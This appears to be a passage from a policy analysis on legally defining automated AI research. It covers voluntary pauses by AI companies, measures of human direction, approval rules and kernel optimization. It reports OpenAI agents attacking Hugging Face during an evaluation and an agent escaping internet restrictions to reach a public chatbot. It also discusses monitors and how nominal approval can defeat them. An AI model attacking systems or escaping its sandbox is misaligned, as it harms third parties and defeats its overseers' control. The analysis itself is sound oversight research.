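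The public comments of 2015 are another useful precedent. The agency published its text as a proposal, and security researchers explained what was wrong with it before anyone had to stop work. NIH's grantees had no such chance in 2025, when NIH suspended tuberculosis studies under a definition already in force. The whole process for the security rule took eight years, which is far too long for AI, but the comment period lasted only two months. Most of the time went into renegotiating the international list and writing a new American rule.

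Export controls also left alone much of what an AI ban would have to cover. Americans could use encryption of any strength at home throughout the 1990s, and a penetration tester who works only for domestic clients, alongside only citizens, rarely has to think about the 2021 rule. The controls applied when something crossed a border or reached a foreigner, which gave officials a definite event to regulate. A frontier company can automate its research without sending anything to anyone, so a ban would have to apply inside the company, where agents may start a new experiment every few minutes.

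## Limits AI companies place on their own models

Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted their own research in 2026, although no law required them to. Their staff had to apply the restrictions to real projects almost immediately, so legislators can treat the restrictions as small tests of a definition of prohibited research. Both companies also limit what customers may do with their models, mainly by contract.

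### Anthropic's 14-day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that developers should slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. In Part 2, dated November 30, he announced a waiting period at Anthropic. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at developing future models. Work on alignment (getting models to behave as intended), security and safety is exempt.

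The rule combines a capability test for whether it covers a model with a purpose test for what staff may do with that model. During the two weeks, Anthropic's agents can keep running pretraining experiments with the previous model, whether or not a person approves each one. Anthropic can also use the new model to build a test for a dangerous capability or to look for ways to make a model less deceptive. If that search finds a training method that also improves coding, the rule doesn't clearly stop Anthropic from using the method in its next model.

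It is also unclear when the 14 days begin. Developers save many versions of a model during training, and a late version may already be better at research than anything else the company has. If the period runs from the end of training, a developer could use those versions early, or declare training finished two weeks before anyone needs the model. A statute could avoid this by banning the restricted use during training as well.

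Anthropic decides which projects count as safety work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile but careful blog post by a programmer, notes that Amodei writes in his essay that an evaluator could judge the line between safety and capabilities work. The post adds that he doesn't say anyone checks the 14 days, logs which jobs used the new model, or publishes the log. Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and could do this. There may also have been little to report by early December, only days after the announcement.

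Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei describes the wait and Anthropic's other voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic may add days to the wait, according to The Straits Times.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. A start date is much easier to define than a research aim, but no easier for outsiders to verify, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. Tech Trenches still believes the schedule changed, because Anthropic's October prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

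### Sixty to ninety days by law

Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait from every frontier company. The other four measures in his proposal are risk assessments before training and internal use, mandatory testing, evaluators with employee-like access, and a government agency that can block training or deployment when a model's safeguards don't match its abilities.

HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece against the plan, summarizes the waiting period in some detail. It would last "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and an agency could lengthen it substantially. During that time nobody could use a significantly more capable frontier model to enhance future frontier models, probably with narrow exceptions for alignment, security and safety. Tech Trenches notes that the essay names no bill text or sponsor for the speed limit. A clause based on the summary might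 look like this:

> *Waiting-period clause (illustration).* For 60 days after a developer finishes training a frontier model that is significantly more capable than its earlier models, no person may use the new model to improve future frontier models, except in alignment, security or safety work. The agency may lengthen this period.

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The comparison is fair in one respect, because a fixed wait limits how often the feedback loop can repeat. If every model must wait *W* days before it helps build the next one, the loop can complete at most 365/*W* cycles in a year, which is 26 with a 14-day wait, six with 60 days and four with 90. But the wait doesn't limit the gain from each cycle. If each new model doubled the pace of research, four cycles would still make research sixteen times as fast.

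Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 and its next major models on November 9, 48 days later. If the law had counted Opus 5.5 as significantly more capable, a 60-day wait starting on its release date would have barred its use in capabilities research until after its successors were released. Training ends before release, so a wait counted from the end of training would have ended sooner, but 60 days is still a much more serious restriction than 14.

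The phrase "significantly more capable" would cause most of the problems. It needs a measure and a reference model, and a developer could avoid it by making a series of small improvements, like the 4 percent gains under the output clause. "Enhance" is also unclear, because it might not cover efficiency gains. In Anthropic's video for investors, which Willison (2026) transcribed, co-founder Tom Brown says the company can use such a gain either to train the same model more cheaply or to train a more intelligent one. A statute that restricted only work on capabilities would therefore exempt savings that a developer can turn into capabilities at any time.

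The time limit is a good thing for Congress to delegate, because an agency can change 60 days to 120 without redefining any research topic, and engineers can understand the change immediately. To satisfy the "intelligible principle" rule, Congress would still have to state the grounds for an extension, such as evidence that evaluators can't examine new models quickly enough.

### The objections to Amodei's plan

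Common Dreams reports several objections that the plan is too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks the proposed waits are too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". The calculation above supports his second point, at least for the waiting period. Amodei's agency could stop an acceleration by blocking models, but only if it set strict thresholds and enforced them.

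Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become, so case-by-case regulation could end up giving companies "a stamp of approval" for continuing dangerously. This objection applies more strongly to Amodei's blocking power than to the waiting period, because the waiting period covers every sufficiently capable model without anyone having to show that it is dangerous.

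Sanders compares the situation to driving toward a cliff and wants to brake instead of easing off the gas. Amodei replies that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country, since only the first reason depends on what rivals do.

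Charlie Bullock of LawAI likes much of the essay but doesn't trust Anthropic to lobby for it. According to Tech Trenches, a 37-page draft bill the company had circulated in Congress would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model. It would have had to show an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Amodei has since promised to make legislation on his five principles one of his top priorities.

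Other critics think the plan would do harm. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who objects that Amodei talks at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also objects that incumbents with many lawyers would write the rules. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports a similar complaint that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, made in August about a proposal for federal testing before release. Sacks called the proposal a "DMV for AI", after the American motor vehicle offices known for long queues, and predicted that it would help China win.

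In Zvi's summary, Amodei's answer on China is that the United States has other ways to slow Chinese developers and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei says that lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. A 90-day wait could reduce it substantially, though probably by less than 90 days, since American companies could continue research with their older models. The wait would set American companies back about equally, provided they all obeyed it.

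Amodei answers the complaint about incumbents by saying that the regulation he supports falls entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies. A critic quoted by HotAir finds this hard to reconcile with Anthropic's sample legislation, which defined a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 operations. The critic puts current frontier models at around 10^27, a hundred times as many. A waiting-period law that used the lower figure could also cover models well behind the frontier, if they were significantly better than their developers' previous models.

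In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee expressing personal views supports laws that keep people in control of AI development. The employee worries that fear of recursive self-improvement will lead to policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as a kind of illness, though researchers have used AI this way for years. This criticism applies less to Amodei's wait than to a general ban, because older models stay available for the same work.

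### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced its first pause on August 18, after its agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation and early tests suggested that its next model might reach the "Critical" level for cyber attacks. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for deployment, while it strengthened its research environments and expanded monitoring. Its largest planned training run also stayed on hold. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, smaller training runs and evaluations would continue, partly to study how the models behaved.

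"Intended for deployment" is a purpose test applied to the model. It suited OpenAI's immediate problem, but in a ban on automated AI research it would leave the same gap as the AI Kill Switch Act, which might not cover a research agent kept for internal use. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI as saying that as models become more capable, the risks of "developing and testing them internally" grow. A rule limited to models meant for customers doesn't address those risks.

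The second pause, in September, was broader. It came after an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The Press Trust of India quoted OpenAI as saying it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a finished model, and tool use includes running code or searching the web.

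Barring the "most capable" models from running code comes much closer to halting autonomous research with them, since an agent has to run code to run an experiment. Agents could still carry on with the next model down, because the restriction wouldn't cover it. A person could also ask the top model to write code without tools, then run the code herself. The research would then be AI-assisted rather than autonomous, which may be what a legislature wants.

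The sentence is also grammatically ambiguous, because "with tool-use" could describe only inference, or training and evaluation too. On the second reading, pretraining could continue, because a model doesn't use tools while it learns to predict text. American courts have no fixed rule for resolving this kind of ambiguity. In *Lockhart v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court applied a phrase at the end of a list only to the last item, while in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) it applied a closing phrase to everything before it. OpenAI seems to have meant the first, broader reading. It later said, in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost".

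Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI didn't exempt safety work that used the paused models, so its staff had less need to decide what counted as safety research. But they also had to stop evaluations that might have helped them understand the danger. A pause without a safety exemption may be acceptable for a few weeks after an incident, but it would be hard to justify in a permanent law.

### OpenAI's proposed limit on intelligence

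OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, was published on the same day as Amodei's second essay. It proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques grows. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The passages in Mint's *People must remain in control of future* include an admission that interpreting such standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment".

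This is a capability-based definition like those in the companies' safety frameworks, and it has no separate rule for automated AI research. Its new element is perplexity, which OpenAI regards, when used alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model gives two successive fragments of a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity on them is 4, the square root of 2 × 8. This means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely fragments each time.

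A single number like this could help define "significantly more capable" in Amodei's waiting period. But a model can become much better at programming through reinforcement learning without predicting text any better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't fully reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026). The figures OpenAI published come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

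### What customers may not build

AI companies restricted their customers' AI research before they restricted their own. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 forbid customers to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Anthropic's commercial terms, as Wired quoted them in 2025, bar customers from using its service to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models".

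The word "compete" makes these rules depend on who does the work. A startup that trains a general chatbot competes with OpenAI, but a hospital that uses the same method to train a model to read X-rays probably doesn't. The terms protect the provider's business and leave it free to do all the same research itself, so a law that copied them would slow every developer except the one whose model was in use.

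Companies have enforced these limits mostly by cutting off access. In August 2025 Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to Claude through its programming interface, saying that OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms by using Anthropic's coding tools. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems is standard practice, and Anthropic said it would make an exception for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Contracts do little to restrain customers who hide their identity. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training their own models.

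Anthropic briefly tried technical enforcement as well. The system card for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026 and excerpted by Willison, described safeguards that would "limit Claude's effectiveness for requests targeting frontier LLM development". Its examples were pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and AI chip design. Customers wouldn't be told that they were getting less effective help. Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations.

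Those figures suggest that Anthropic thought its software could tell frontier research from ordinary programming. They don't include an error rate, and a request to repair a data loader could easily be mistaken for work on a pretraining pipeline. The secrecy was a worse fault, because customers who don't know a rule applies to them can't follow it or challenge mistakes. Willison reports that Anthropic walked the policy back after widespread outrage from researchers.

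Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed the reverse rule. The laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, and everyone else would have access to it. Howard doesn't want to slow recursive self-improvement, but he argues that under this rule the frontier wouldn't advance "by definition". The frontier could still advance, however, because a competitor could use the top model to build a better one. The rule would do more to stop one company from pulling far ahead than to slow the field.

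| Rule | What it restricts | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | A new frontier model in research on more capable successors | The same research with older models; safety and security work with the new one |
| Amodei's proposed law | The same use, for 60 to 90 days or longer | The same research with older models; probably narrow safety exceptions |
| OpenAI's August pause | Reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment; the largest planned run | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
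| OpenAI's September pause | Training, evaluation and tool use with the most capable models | Work with less capable models; answers without tools |
| Contract terms | Customers' work on competing models | The provider's own research |
| Fable 5 safeguards, later walked back | Customers' requests aimed at frontier model development | Most other coding; Anthropic's own research |

### How much the trials can prove

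A voluntary rule can show whether engineers understand a definition and how much work it interrupts. It is much weaker evidence of how well the wording would constrain a company trying to evade it, because the company that follows the rule also wrote it and decides what it means.

A company can also change the limits it sets for itself. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model under the third level without having published everything it had promised about the fourth. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic's main version history didn't explicitly mention that the promise had been removed, though a marked-up copy linked from the same page did. Anthropic can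 also change the 2026 version at any time, as Zvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

The 14-day wait could still produce useful evidence if Anthropic let its outside evaluators classify the same projects independently. They could publish how many projects fell into each category and how often they disagreed with the company, without revealing any research methods. Frequent disagreement would be a warning to anyone planning to put the same exemption into a criminal law.

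## Measuring how far humans direct AI research

Several proposed restrictions on automated AI research depend on how much people are involved in it. Khanna's summary refers to models that act "on their own", and *A Narrow Path* would bar AI systems from any major role in improving AI. Projects often fall between AI-assisted and autonomous research, so an inspector applying one of these rules would need a way to measure how much people direct the work.

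Six obvious measures of how far humans direct AI research are the share of code that AI systems write, who sets the research question, who picks the next experiment, how long agents run unattended, how often people intervene, and how much of the output people review. Companies have published figures relevant to most of these, but outsiders can check very few of the figures. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, finds that the existing evidence is insufficient for measuring or forecasting automated AI research and depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by the companies.

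### Code, running time and interventions

The share of code written by AI is the easiest to count because programmers' tools record the origin of each change. Claude writes more than 90 percent of the code at Anthropic, but that figure is weak evidence of who directs the research. The share is the same whether a researcher specifies every setting of an experiment and has an agent write the code, or asks for "something better" and accepts whatever the agent returns.

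Running time is also easy to measure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyzed millions of interactions with agents, found that the company's coding agent was working for longer without a person. But long runs aren't always a sign of autonomy. An agent that waits twelve hours for a training run designed by a person makes no decisions while it waits, whereas another agent might choose and start fifty small experiments in an hour.

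METR's "time horizon" measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, not how far humans direct its work, though the two are easy to confuse. Anthropic cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. The figure refers to tasks that would take a skilled person that long and that the model completes about half the time, not to how long the model ran unattended.

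The best published data on interventions come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By this definition, the intern does AI-assisted research, however long it works alone.

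OpenAI used an AI classifier to measure how often agents succeeded at tasks its researchers had given them, grouped by how long a person would need to do them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. Among successful tasks of four to eight hours, more than half still involved at least one human intervention. The analysis excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, and OpenAI calls its measurement efforts preliminary.

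Counting interventions gives a reminder to continue the same weight as a change of method, unless somebody sorts them by type. As agents improve, they should need fewer corrections, so the same staff with the same authority would appear to direct less of the work. If a law required a minimum number of interventions, a company could easily meet it with trivial messages.

### The automation index

The research institute Epoch AI tried to measure the whole job of AI research in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than sixty tasks at a frontier AI company, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings, and rates each one on a scale from 0 to 5.

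| Level | What the AI system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Not used | Nothing useful | All the work |
| 1. Marginal | Helps occasionally with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | The work, much as before |
| 2. Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of it and review everything |
| 3. Collaborates | Does large chunks | Direct it closely, make the decisions and combine the pieces |
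| 4. Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct its course and approve the output |
| 5. Autonomous | Does the task from start to finish | Little or nothing |

Anthropic used this scale for its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above. None of the measured work was at level 5, where an AI system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without human involvement.

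If a statute adopted the scale, its effect would depend almost entirely on the level at which its ban started. By Anthropic's figures, a ban starting at level 5 would cover none of the company's measured research, one starting at level 4 about a quarter, and one starting at level 3 over nine-tenths. A ban starting at level 5 would also come late for a government worried about the pace of research. METR criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI systems fully automate it.

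The ratings are also weak evidence for a court. Anthropic had its own models produce them from internal records such as Slack messages, which may not show what a researcher decided in a conversation. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". Roughly two-thirds of Anthropic's work was at level 3, so a rater who defined "close" direction slightly differently could move a lot of it to level 4. The rise since February is probably too large for differences in rating to explain all of it, but a legal limit of 25 percent would be hard to enforce against a score of 26 percent.

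Whether research counts as assisted or autonomous on the scale also depends on the unit of work being classified. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find a better training setting, and the agent spends the afternoon choosing and running twenty experiments before reporting back. The afternoon's work was autonomous because no human made decisions between the steps, but the project as a whole was AI-assisted because the researcher chose the question and judged the result. A statute that forbids autonomous research therefore has to specify whether the ban applies to experiments, tasks or projects.

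Companies could at least publish more of the underlying data. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, the blogger astrangeattractor summarizes a paper they co-wrote that proposes 14 metrics, mainly for AI companies to track. The blogger points out that benchmarks don't show how much of companies' research is actually automated, and that there is little data on how automation affects oversight.

### Choosing the question and the next experiment

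Who chooses what to study probably matters more to human control than who writes the code. OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. As partial support, it sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's categories and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. But an agent can abandon a line of research in one sentence and then write a thousand lines of code for the next one, so planning would be a small share of its output even if the agent made every important decision.

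It is harder to establish who picks the next experiment. According to The Decoder, Anthropic sees itself on a path where efficiency keeps rising and people keep control of the research direction. But records can make that control look greater than it is. For example, if an agent lists five possible experiments and recommends the first, and the researcher clicks on it, the log will record a human choice.

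*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents make such choices. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables no longer resembles the data the model was built for. The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, separate credits for chips, and web access.

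The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to hit errors they couldn't resolve. The original authors then graded both results as they would conference submissions and rejected them, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Poor judgment explains most of the failure. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, after small and inadequate tests. The agent on the personas project had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in similar ways.

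Kirgis and colleagues warn that two papers are a small sample and that the graders knew an AI system had written the work. The team also doesn't know how much frontier development needs open-ended research rather than steady improvement on a fixed score, which agents do much better. Some AI researchers interviewed years earlier for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* had asked for harder, more open-ended tests.

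The study shows drafters that AI agents can do research almost entirely autonomously and still do it badly. People intervened three times, to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing, and they never chose an experiment. But people had set the research question, so the whole project would count as human-directed under a rule that required only that.

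### One project, four verdicts

A worked example shows how far the measures can disagree. On Monday at 9 a.m., a researcher asks several agents to find a better mix of pretraining data. Over the next seven days, they run 200 experiments on small models. She approves their plans at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. each weekday, and each of the ten approvals covers the next twenty experiments. She changes six experiments and accepts the rest as proposed.

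| Measure | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the question | The researcher | Human-directed |
| Experiments covered by an approval | 200 of 200 | Human-directed |
| Experiments that a person designed or changed | 6 of 200, or 3 percent | Autonomous |
| Longest time between human decisions | 64 hours, from Friday evening to Monday morning | Autonomous under a 24-hour limit, human-directed under a 72-hour limit |

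The approval figure is the least stable. If the company's rules treated each signature as covering only the first experiment in its batch, the share would fall from 100 percent to 5 percent (10 of 200) with no change in what anyone did. A company that could choose its own measure would presumably report the 100 percent figure.

The project falls between two of the test activities, the approved and the unapproved pretraining experiments. Whether it is closer to the approved ones depends on what the researcher did during the project's ten approvals. If she spent twenty minutes on each approval, she had one minute per experiment.

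### Nominal approval

Nominal approval means a person signs off on work she can't really review. She may lack the time, expertise or information, or she may know that her manager would overrule a refusal. Her signature still appears in the log, so an inspector who only counts signatures will conclude that humans are fully in control.

Capacity to review AI work is already short. At Anthropic, human code review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or about 25 hours of agent activity per person in an eight-hour day. If checking the work took a tenth as long as doing it, each person would spend two and a half hours a day on review, and if it took a third as long, review would fill the entire day.

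Nobody has good figures for the real ratio, but the reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues needed days to grade each agent's six days of work. Although they were experts on the exact question, they struggled with the agents' writing. One found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important." An approver who sees only a two-paragraph summary of such work has little basis for refusing it.

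"Share of output reviewed" is an ambiguous measure because companies can use AI systems as reviewers. At Anthropic, an automated monitor checks every action by agents on the company's most-used internal platform before it happens. Mint reports that the monitor analyzed more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. A second automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. Business Today adds that this system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. These figures imply that it screens 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and that people see about one in every one or two million through this channel.

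An inspector could report that Anthropic reviews all of its agents' actions or that its staff review almost none. Neither report would be quite fair, because the monitoring software looks for unsafe behavior and researchers also read code and results as they work. But a statute that requires "review" without specifying human review would let a company comply with software alone.

An inspector can check the log for signs of nominal approval, such as an approver who never opened the results or who approved forty plans in ten minutes. A low refusal rate is weaker evidence, since good agents may propose mostly sensible experiments. A better method would be to add deliberately flawed proposals to the queue and see whether anyone stops them. Airport security services similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to check that screeners are paying attention.

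### Who is supervising the car

Road law has dealt with the same problem. SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels. At level 0 the driver does all the driving, perhaps with warnings from the car, and at level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed. At level 2 the car handles both, but the driver must keep watching the road. At level 3 the system drives under certain conditions, and the person must take over when asked. At level 4 nobody needs to take over under those conditions, and at level 5 the system can drive under all conditions.

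The driving automation levels resemble Epoch AI's, but they assign roles instead of estimating shares of the work. A car that does 99 percent of the steering on a motorway may still be at level 2, because a person is supposed to be watching. This is an advantage for a law about human control, since the category doesn't change when the machine gets slightly better. But the manufacturer decides what the person is supposed to do, and the person may not do it.

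An AI company could argue that a ban on automated research doesn't apply to it because an employee monitors its agents. Uber made a similar argument about its self-driving cars. California required a permit to test vehicles that could drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco without a permit, arguing that the rule didn't apply because its cars needed a person to monitor them. The state revoked the registrations of sixteen cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona.

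In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone and that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. A ban on autonomous research could produce a similar result if it punished the junior employee who signed the approvals but not the managers who assigned her four hundred approvals a day.

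Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 handles responsibility better. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. While an authorized system is driving, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives, and a company is responsible instead. The definition transfers to AI research fairly well, except for the word "immediate", because a researcher may need a day to discover that an experiment was a bad idea, while a driver can see a hazard and brake within a second or two.

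### A human-direction test

The earlier example of an approval clause required advance approval from an employee with authority to refuse. A stricter version could also cover approval in name only.

> *Human-direction clause (illustration).* Research is autonomous if an AI system starts an experiment without a valid approval. An approval is valid only if (a) an employee with authority to refuse gave it in advance; (b) that employee had the expertise, information and time to judge the work, and recorded a reason; and (c) it covers no more than 20 experiments and expires after 24 hours. The developer must be able to show that each approval was valid.

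In the worked example, every approval meets the limit of twenty experiments. Friday evening's approval expires on Saturday at 5 p.m., so any experiment an agent starts between then and Monday morning is autonomous. The other approvals are valid if twenty minutes is enough to judge twenty experiments. That might be enough time if the experiments differ only in the proportion of computer code in the data, but probably not if each tries a new training method.

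The part of the test that addresses nominal approval is also the vaguest. The regulator could make it more predictable by publishing examples or a minimum review time, though a company could meet the minimum by leaving a window open on a screen. An AI agent could also write the "reason" for the employee to paste in. Putting the burden of proof on the developer fits a licensing rule better than a criminal one, because in an American criminal case the prosecution would have to prove that an approval was invalid.

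A developer can also interpret the word "experiment" broadly. One script can try a thousand settings, and a company would call that a single experiment. A limit on chip time per approval would be harder to get around, but an agent can learn a lot from experiments that use very little chip time.

The clause would also do little to slow a company that can afford enough reviewers. Fifty qualified employees could authorize 10,000 experiments a day if each gave ten valid approvals. That might satisfy a legislature that wants people to understand and control what the agents do, but not one that wants AI to improve more slowly.

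## Kernel optimization and ordinary software engineering

AI agents need the least human direction on tasks where a computer can check their work, such as kernel optimization. Software can test whether a kernel returns the right numbers and measure how fast it runs. Engineers tend to regard kernel optimization as ordinary programming, so legislators would be under pressure to exempt it from a ban on automated AI research. The exemption would be easy to justify if the gains were small and it stayed limited to kernels.

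### How an agent speeds up a kernel

NVIDIA estimates that matrix multiplication, which combines large grids of numbers, makes up about 70 percent of the arithmetic when a finished language model runs. Attention, the operation that relates each fragment of text to the others, makes up another 25 percent.

An AI chip has a small, fast memory beside its arithmetic units and a much larger, slower one further away. The kernel controls how the chip cuts grids of numbers into blocks and when it fetches each block. With a bad arrangement, the arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data, so a better arrangement produces the same numbers sooner.

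Engineers usually give the agent a working kernel and a test program. The agent then repeats these steps:

1. It proposes a change to the code, such as a different block size.
2. A compiler translates the code into instructions for the chip. If that fails, the agent reads the error message and tries again.
3. The test program runs the kernel on sample inputs and compares the results with those of a slow but reliable version.
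4. If the results agree within a small tolerance, the test program times the kernel.
5. The agent uses the timing to choose its next change.

The first well-documented case at a frontier company is AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini models to propose code and automatic tests to score it. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a better way to divide up a matrix multiplication, which made one of Gemini's kernels 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. The system also sped up an attention kernel by up to 32.5 percent, and it reduced the time needed for kernel optimization from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments.

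The saving in training time was much smaller because the kernel accounted for only part of that time. If "23 percent faster" means 1.23 times the speed, the kernel took up about 5 percent of the training time, since 0.05 × (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.01.

Suppose instead that a kernel takes up 40 percent of a training run and an agent makes it 1.3 times as fast. The run now takes

0.6 + 0.4/1.3 ≈ 0.91

of the original time, a cut of about 9 percent. The same budget therefore buys 1/0.91 ≈ 1.10 times as much training, or 10 percent more.

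In this example, the model's design and training data stay the same, and nobody learns anything new about AI. The work still counts as capabilities research under an efficiency test, including the one in MIRI's book draft, because the developer can use the saving for a longer training run.

A faster kernel does about the same arithmetic, so under a cap on arithmetic operations the developer could only reach the cap sooner and run more experiments in the time saved. If the law instead limits the number of chips, or doesn't limit computing power at all, the developer can put the whole 10 percent into training.

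### The results of 2026

Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks the new model to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. Anthropic reports an average speed-up of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

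The 52-fold speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world figure, and the company doesn't train its own models 52 times faster as a result. Comparing the models' speed-ups is more informative because they all did the same task.

NVIDIA's SOL-ExecBench measures kernels against a physical limit. A chip can't finish before it has done all the arithmetic and moved all the data, so the longer of those two times is the least that any kernel could take. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, define a kernel's score as

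*S* = (*B* − *L*) / ((*K* − *L*) + (*B* − *L*)),

where *K* is the kernel's time, *B* is the time of an already optimized baseline and *L* is the limit. With a baseline of 10 milliseconds, a limit of 2 and a new kernel that takes 4, the score is 8/(2 + 8) = 0.8. A kernel that only matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1.

On November 11, 2026, an Amazon system ranked first on three of the benchmark's public leaderboards. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system's kernels were on average 4.4 times as fast as the baseline across 209 problems. The system ran more than a thousand Claude Opus 5.5 agent sessions at once, and a controlling agent chose which kernel to develop next and in which direction. People took no part in the search, but they approved fixes to the surrounding software, allocated computing power and decided what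 to submit. Half of the kernels were longer than about 7,000 lines, and the agents wrote them faster than a person could check them.

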